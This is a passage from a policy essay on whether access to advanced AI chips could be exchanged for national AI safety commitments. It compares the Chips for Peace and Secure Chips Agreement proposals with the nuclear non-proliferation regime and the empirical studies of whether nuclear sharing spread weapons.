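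The present rules make even this difficult in Indonesia, where an order for three servers needs the same kind of licence as an order for 3,000. BIS could restore a much smaller version of the 2025 allowance, such as 24 H100s per customer per year. That would be 380,000 TPP, or about 1.4% of the old allowance. A smuggler would need 42 front companies to collect 1,000 chips in a year, and BIS could make smuggling harder still by limiting the allowance to universities, hospitals and public bodies whose chips report their location.

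## Can access to chips be traded for safety commitments?

If hospitals could buy a few chips without a licence as long as the chips reported their location, they would be accepting a safeguard in exchange for hardware. Some researchers propose a similar trade between states, in which a government would receive chips, access to models or other benefits in return for regulating AI developers on its territory and stopping anyone from passing chips on to prohibited users. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing benefits could draw countries into international safety agreements if access depended on following the rules.

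No group of states has adopted such a scheme. Two proposals from 2024 set out possible terms, and both borrow from the agreements that govern nuclear technology.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement in which each member makes three commitments.

The first is to regulate frontier AI. Members would hold developers on their territory to common standards covering only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI agents. Developers or regulators would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not apply to models without such capabilities. To find frontier developers, governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing power.

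The members that gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits by funding programmes for the others, especially poorer ones. Recipients could choose from options such as cheap access to models, computing power reserved for inference, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, partly because some poorer countries feel that nuclear aid programmes fell short of their promises.

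Finally, members would keep high-risk models, and the means of building them, away from non-members. They would coordinate export controls on chips and require developers to protect model weights from theft. This part could begin as a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Members could later extend the controls to large amounts of rented computing power and to dangerous model weights.

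The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to make all three commitments could join. A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, and members would also assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

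The commitments support one another. Shared benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. But O'Keefe warns that a country could join, accept chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. Remote access avoids this problem because the supplier can cut it off when the country leaves.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

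Belfield proposes two separate institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, check whether countries follow them and promote wider access to the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could try again after improving its rules.

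The agreement could start with few members. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies control the essential steps of chip production. He expects them to take part because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a place whose lax rules attract AI developers as a tax haven attracts money. Other countries would join to keep their access to chips.

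Belfield sets out four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Registry | Companies record every transfer of an advanced chip. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. |
| Chain of custody | The last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors visit randomly chosen sites. |
| Functions in the chips | New chips must include features such as location checks or limits on linking. |
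| Link to safety rules | Members refuse large orders from countries outside the agency's system. |

Only the stage that links chip access to safety rules trades chips for safety. The earlier stages would make ordinary export controls stricter, and governments could stop there. American policy is moving toward stricter controls without the safety link. Nvidia requires many foreign cloud companies to use its location software, and the Chip Security Act could lead to a register of exported chips, but neither measure requires the buyer's government to regulate AI developers.

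Inspections would also develop gradually. The agency could begin by comparing developers' published safety policies with their actions, then add remote checks of chips, and eventually visit the largest data centres. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, did not agree its model for broad inspections until the early 1970s.

The two proposals differ mainly in what a country must do to receive chips:

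| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The United States and democratic allies | The countries that control the chip supply chain |
| What a country must do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and help enforce export controls | Meet the agency's safety standards and track its chips |
| Who inspects | A central organisation and other members | The International AI Agency, with audits of chip suppliers |
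| What outsiders lose | Frontier chips and high-risk models, and possibly cloud access | Large quantities of the most advanced chips |
| What happens after a breach | Expulsion and loss of supply | No more large orders until the country complies |

Small countries would have fewer obligations under Belfield's version, since they wouldn't have to help run a system of export controls. But they would also be guaranteed less, because the agency would promote access to AI, whereas O'Keefe's version would oblige the richest members to pay for it.

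### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes while limiting its military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on both tasks four years later, under a statute that requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The agency's early inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

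The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, set out a broader exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also barred members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA could inspect the material.

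Suppliers tightened these conditions over time. In the 1970s, they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which requires inspections and a promise of peaceful use. From 1978, the United States refused to export nuclear technology unless the buyer opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those built without American help. The rest of the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

Some buyers have accepted an even stricter condition. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes the American "Gold Standard", under which a country gives up making its own nuclear fuel because the same process can bring it close to making a bomb. The United Arab Emirates accepted this in 2009, and Taiwan did later.

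An AI deal comparable to a nuclear one would give a country chips for running models if it gave up training frontier models. This would be harder to enforce than the nuclear deal because the chips that run a model can also train one, whereas a power reactor can't enrich uranium. The supplier would have to limit the number of chips or the links between them, or monitor how the country used the chips.

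### Did sharing nuclear technology spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that countries with more civilian nuclear agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The data set, described in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), covers more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. The effect extended to help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

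*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examines a narrower and more dangerous kind of help, including bomb designs and plants that make bomb fuel. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such help. Kroenig compares individual cases, then uses statistics to control for other causes such as industrial capacity, and finds that recipients were more likely to acquire weapons.

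Kroenig argues that outside help with a nuclear program saves a country money and years of trial and error, and can bring it close to a bomb before other governments have time to react. In 1958, Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design. By 1967, Israel could assemble a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

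Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about nuclear power. Miller finds 28 countries that had power reactors operating or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had begun a power programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons. So of the 33 countries that began or inherited a power programme without already pursuing weapons, 15% pursued them later.

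Miller also compared countries with and without nuclear power, using data for every country and year from 1954 to 2000. The difference in their chances of starting a weapons programme was not statistically significant. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller suggests two reasons. A power programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a weapons programme alongside it is harder to hide. A power programme also makes sanctions more damaging, because a country that lost its fuel supply could lose much of its electricity. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

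### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measure different kinds of help. Miller counts only power programmes, Fuhrmann counts many kinds of civilian cooperation, and Kroenig counts direct help with the hardest steps towards a bomb. All three could be right if power reactors add little risk but research reactors, training and fuel plants add more.

Miller's measure misses some kinds of help, such as the help India received before its first nuclear test. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, which it called a peaceful experiment. The test led suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

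The United States successfully restrained South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. South Korea had started the programme before it began building power reactors, and in the 1970s it arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the purchase would damage the two countries' alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The threat to its energy programme probably mattered, but South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and few buyers of AI chips depend on the United States to that extent.

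The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian agreements, so Fuhrmann's correlation may partly reflect the recipients' earlier intentions. Miller's result has a different weakness, which is that few countries started weapons programmes. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, an article critical of nuclear power, emphasises that the yearly chance of starting one was more than twice as high in countries with a power reactor operating or under construction. With so few cases, a difference of this size could be real or due to chance.

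The nuclear record supports sharing technology with conditions more than sharing it freely. Miller argues that nuclear power is only weakly linked to nuclear weapons largely because governments feared such a link and worked to prevent it. India received its reactor before most of those conditions existed.

The countries that accepted safety conditions in exchange for chips would mostly be ones that posed little danger anyway. Miller argues that a country trying to hide a nuclear weapons programme may do better without nuclear power, because nuclear power attracts attention. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and wrongly expected any future one to depend on a large foreign reactor. A government planning dangerous AI work could similarly stay outside a chip agreement and use smuggled or rented chips, although other countries' participation would leave it fewer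 places to buy or rent them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium and chips are both hard to produce, which is why the comparison appeals to people worried about misuse. As the basis for a trade, however, chips differ from nuclear technology in ways that both help and hurt the supplier:

| Feature of AI | How it helps the supplier | How it hurts the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips age within a few years | Members need new chips to keep up | Better algorithms make old chips more useful |
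| Commercial demand is huge | Almost every country wants what the supplier offers | There are far more buyers to check, and each refusal costs sales |
| People can use chips remotely | The supplier can share computing power and later withdraw it | Outsiders can rent chips inside a member country |
| Software is easy to copy | Sharing a safe model costs little | One leaked model can serve every outsider |

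Belfield relies on chips becoming outdated to make the threat of exclusion effective, since a country can't stockpile them and still compete at the frontier several years later. An expelled member's share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly, as would that of a government that had seized foreign chips. By contrast, a nuclear reactor can run for 40 years or more, and plutonium remains usable for far longer.

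But an expelled member could still become more dangerous in absolute terms. Suppose it has 35,000 GB300s, which have about as much computing power as 119,000 H100s. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, after two years it could train a model that would take about 12 million H100s to train today. Expulsion would stop it from leading the race, but it could still build something that its former partners consider too dangerous to build now.

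Suppliers can give a country remote access to as much computing power as it needs and cut it off within minutes if it breaks the agreement. Nuclear suppliers never had this option. For this to work, every member state's data centres must check their customers. Otherwise, an expelled country could rent computing power through an intermediary in a member state.

The biggest weakness of trading chips for safety commitments is that software is easy to copy, and neither proposal would keep a determined group from getting the few chips needed to run a leaked model. An agreement can therefore control who trains the next frontier model much better than who uses one that has leaked or been released. Members would also need to agree on when a developer may release a model's weights, which neither proposal settles in detail.

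### Coercion and unequal status

A country that controls the chips has more bargaining power than one that needs them. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into adopting policies against their own interests. They add that people who value self-determination may see this as a drawback, while governments that want influence may see it as an advantage.

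The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been criticized as unfair for decades because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could seem just as unfair, and says large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent new limits. The reply is that American export controls already restrict buyers around the world, and that under an agreement those buyers would at least know what they had to do to get more chips.

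That reply is convincing for countries that already face restrictions. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries needed American licences for advanced chips before November 2026, and the new rule added five. Most buyers in the other 150 or so countries need no licence, so Belfield's agreement would add a condition for them. But it would apply only to large orders, so a university buying a few hundred chips could probably ignore it.

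O'Keefe's proposal is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the leading states would have to obey the same safety rules as everyone else. The United States might struggle to qualify, since the White House Accord has no penalties. O'Keefe also thinks governments may be lenient with their own leading companies and will find it harder to regulate their own military projects than private ones.

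A country will want more in return for cooperating if it has to give up more. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, from power sharing, which gives the recipient new capabilities or a say in how the leading models are built. A country without frontier developers might pass safety laws in return for cheap access to models. China would be unlikely to stop its own frontier work for that. It might want some control over American AI, which the US government would be very reluctant to give.

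### Would suppliers keep their promises?

A country that makes safety commitments in exchange for chips has to act before it knows whether the supplier will keep its word. It passes laws, pays inspectors and builds data centres designed for American chips. If the supplier then changes the terms, the country can repeal its laws, but it can't easily recover the money it spent.

US policy in 2025 and 2026 gives buyers good reason to worry. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after announcing it. In 2026, it eased limits on chip sales to China and then restricted five more countries. Some of these changes helped buyers, but none gave them terms they could plan around.

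In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which was the kind of help Washington wanted. Sixteen months later, the United States required a licence for almost every advanced chip sent there. American officials could argue that the permits had not stopped diversion, but other governments would still see that cooperation had not secured Malaysia's supply.

Companies could make the same complaint. The Diffusion Rule offered more chips in return for security measures, which was a small version of the proposed trade, but Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed that offer. The new rule also restricts what owners may do with chips they bought earlier.

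If there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier will make the terms much worse, the terms have a 66% chance of lasting four years, about the useful life of a chip. If the yearly risk is 25%, that chance falls to 32%. A country that bore the costs in advance and received the benefits only if the terms lasted would then need to expect benefits worth about three times its costs to justify joining.

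*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make promises more credible. The parties could move in small, reversible steps, let an international body check both sides, or write the deal into a treaty. The supplier could also place something valuable in escrow with a third party, who would hand it over if the supplier broke the agreement. Money would work better than chips, which lose value while in escrow.

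These methods may fail if AI becomes extremely powerful. The leading state might then gain so much wealth and military strength that no penalty could hurt it. Other governments that expected this might refuse a deal, even if the leader meant to keep it.

Aarne and Petrie point out that if rival blocs each supplied a security processor for the same chip, countries outside the blocs could also trust it, as long as the blocs did not conspire. The second processor might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. This arrangement could stop a supplier from secretly tampering with chips it had already delivered, but the supplier could still refuse to sell the next generation.

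The United States already makes an informal trade with the five countries in the November rule, since they may get more licences if they improve their export controls. But it does not promise a specific number of chips or ask for rules on frontier AI.

### China as a supplier outside the agreement

Exclusion is a weak threat if a country can buy elsewhere. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's study, the United States has less power to set conditions for buyers of nuclear technology as its nuclear industry declines and it sells less.

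Pakistan's nuclear program shows how much one outside supplier can matter. According to Miller, the United States at least partly succeeded in the 1970s in blocking sensitive nuclear exports to Pakistan or tightening the conditions on them. But between 1981 and 1986, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon in 1990. Kroenig finds in *Exporting the Bomb* that states provide such help mainly for strategic reasons, especially when it constrains an enemy, and not because they need the money. China might likewise supply AI chips to a country that the United States had excluded, even at a loss.

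For now, it has only enough chips to supply a few favoured countries. But it can also offer open-weight models, which don't require safety commitments from the recipient's government.

Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility and the danger of espionage. O'Keefe leaves open whether China would be a member, but expects that China's absence would seriously weaken the scheme if China develops an independent chip industry.

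The nuclear system included the main rival, the Soviet Union, which Miller notes also used fuel supplies and inspections to control its allies' nuclear programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now includes all five countries whose companies build most of the world's power reactors, among them the United States, Russia and China. These governments disagree about a great deal, but each has reasons not to want more nuclear-armed states.

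The United States and China could start with a similarly narrow agreement, such as one not to supply large clusters to countries that lack basic safety rules and customer checks. Neither would have to share its best models or stop its own research. The United States would have more to offer if the talks took place while China still wants its chips, before Huawei can replace them.
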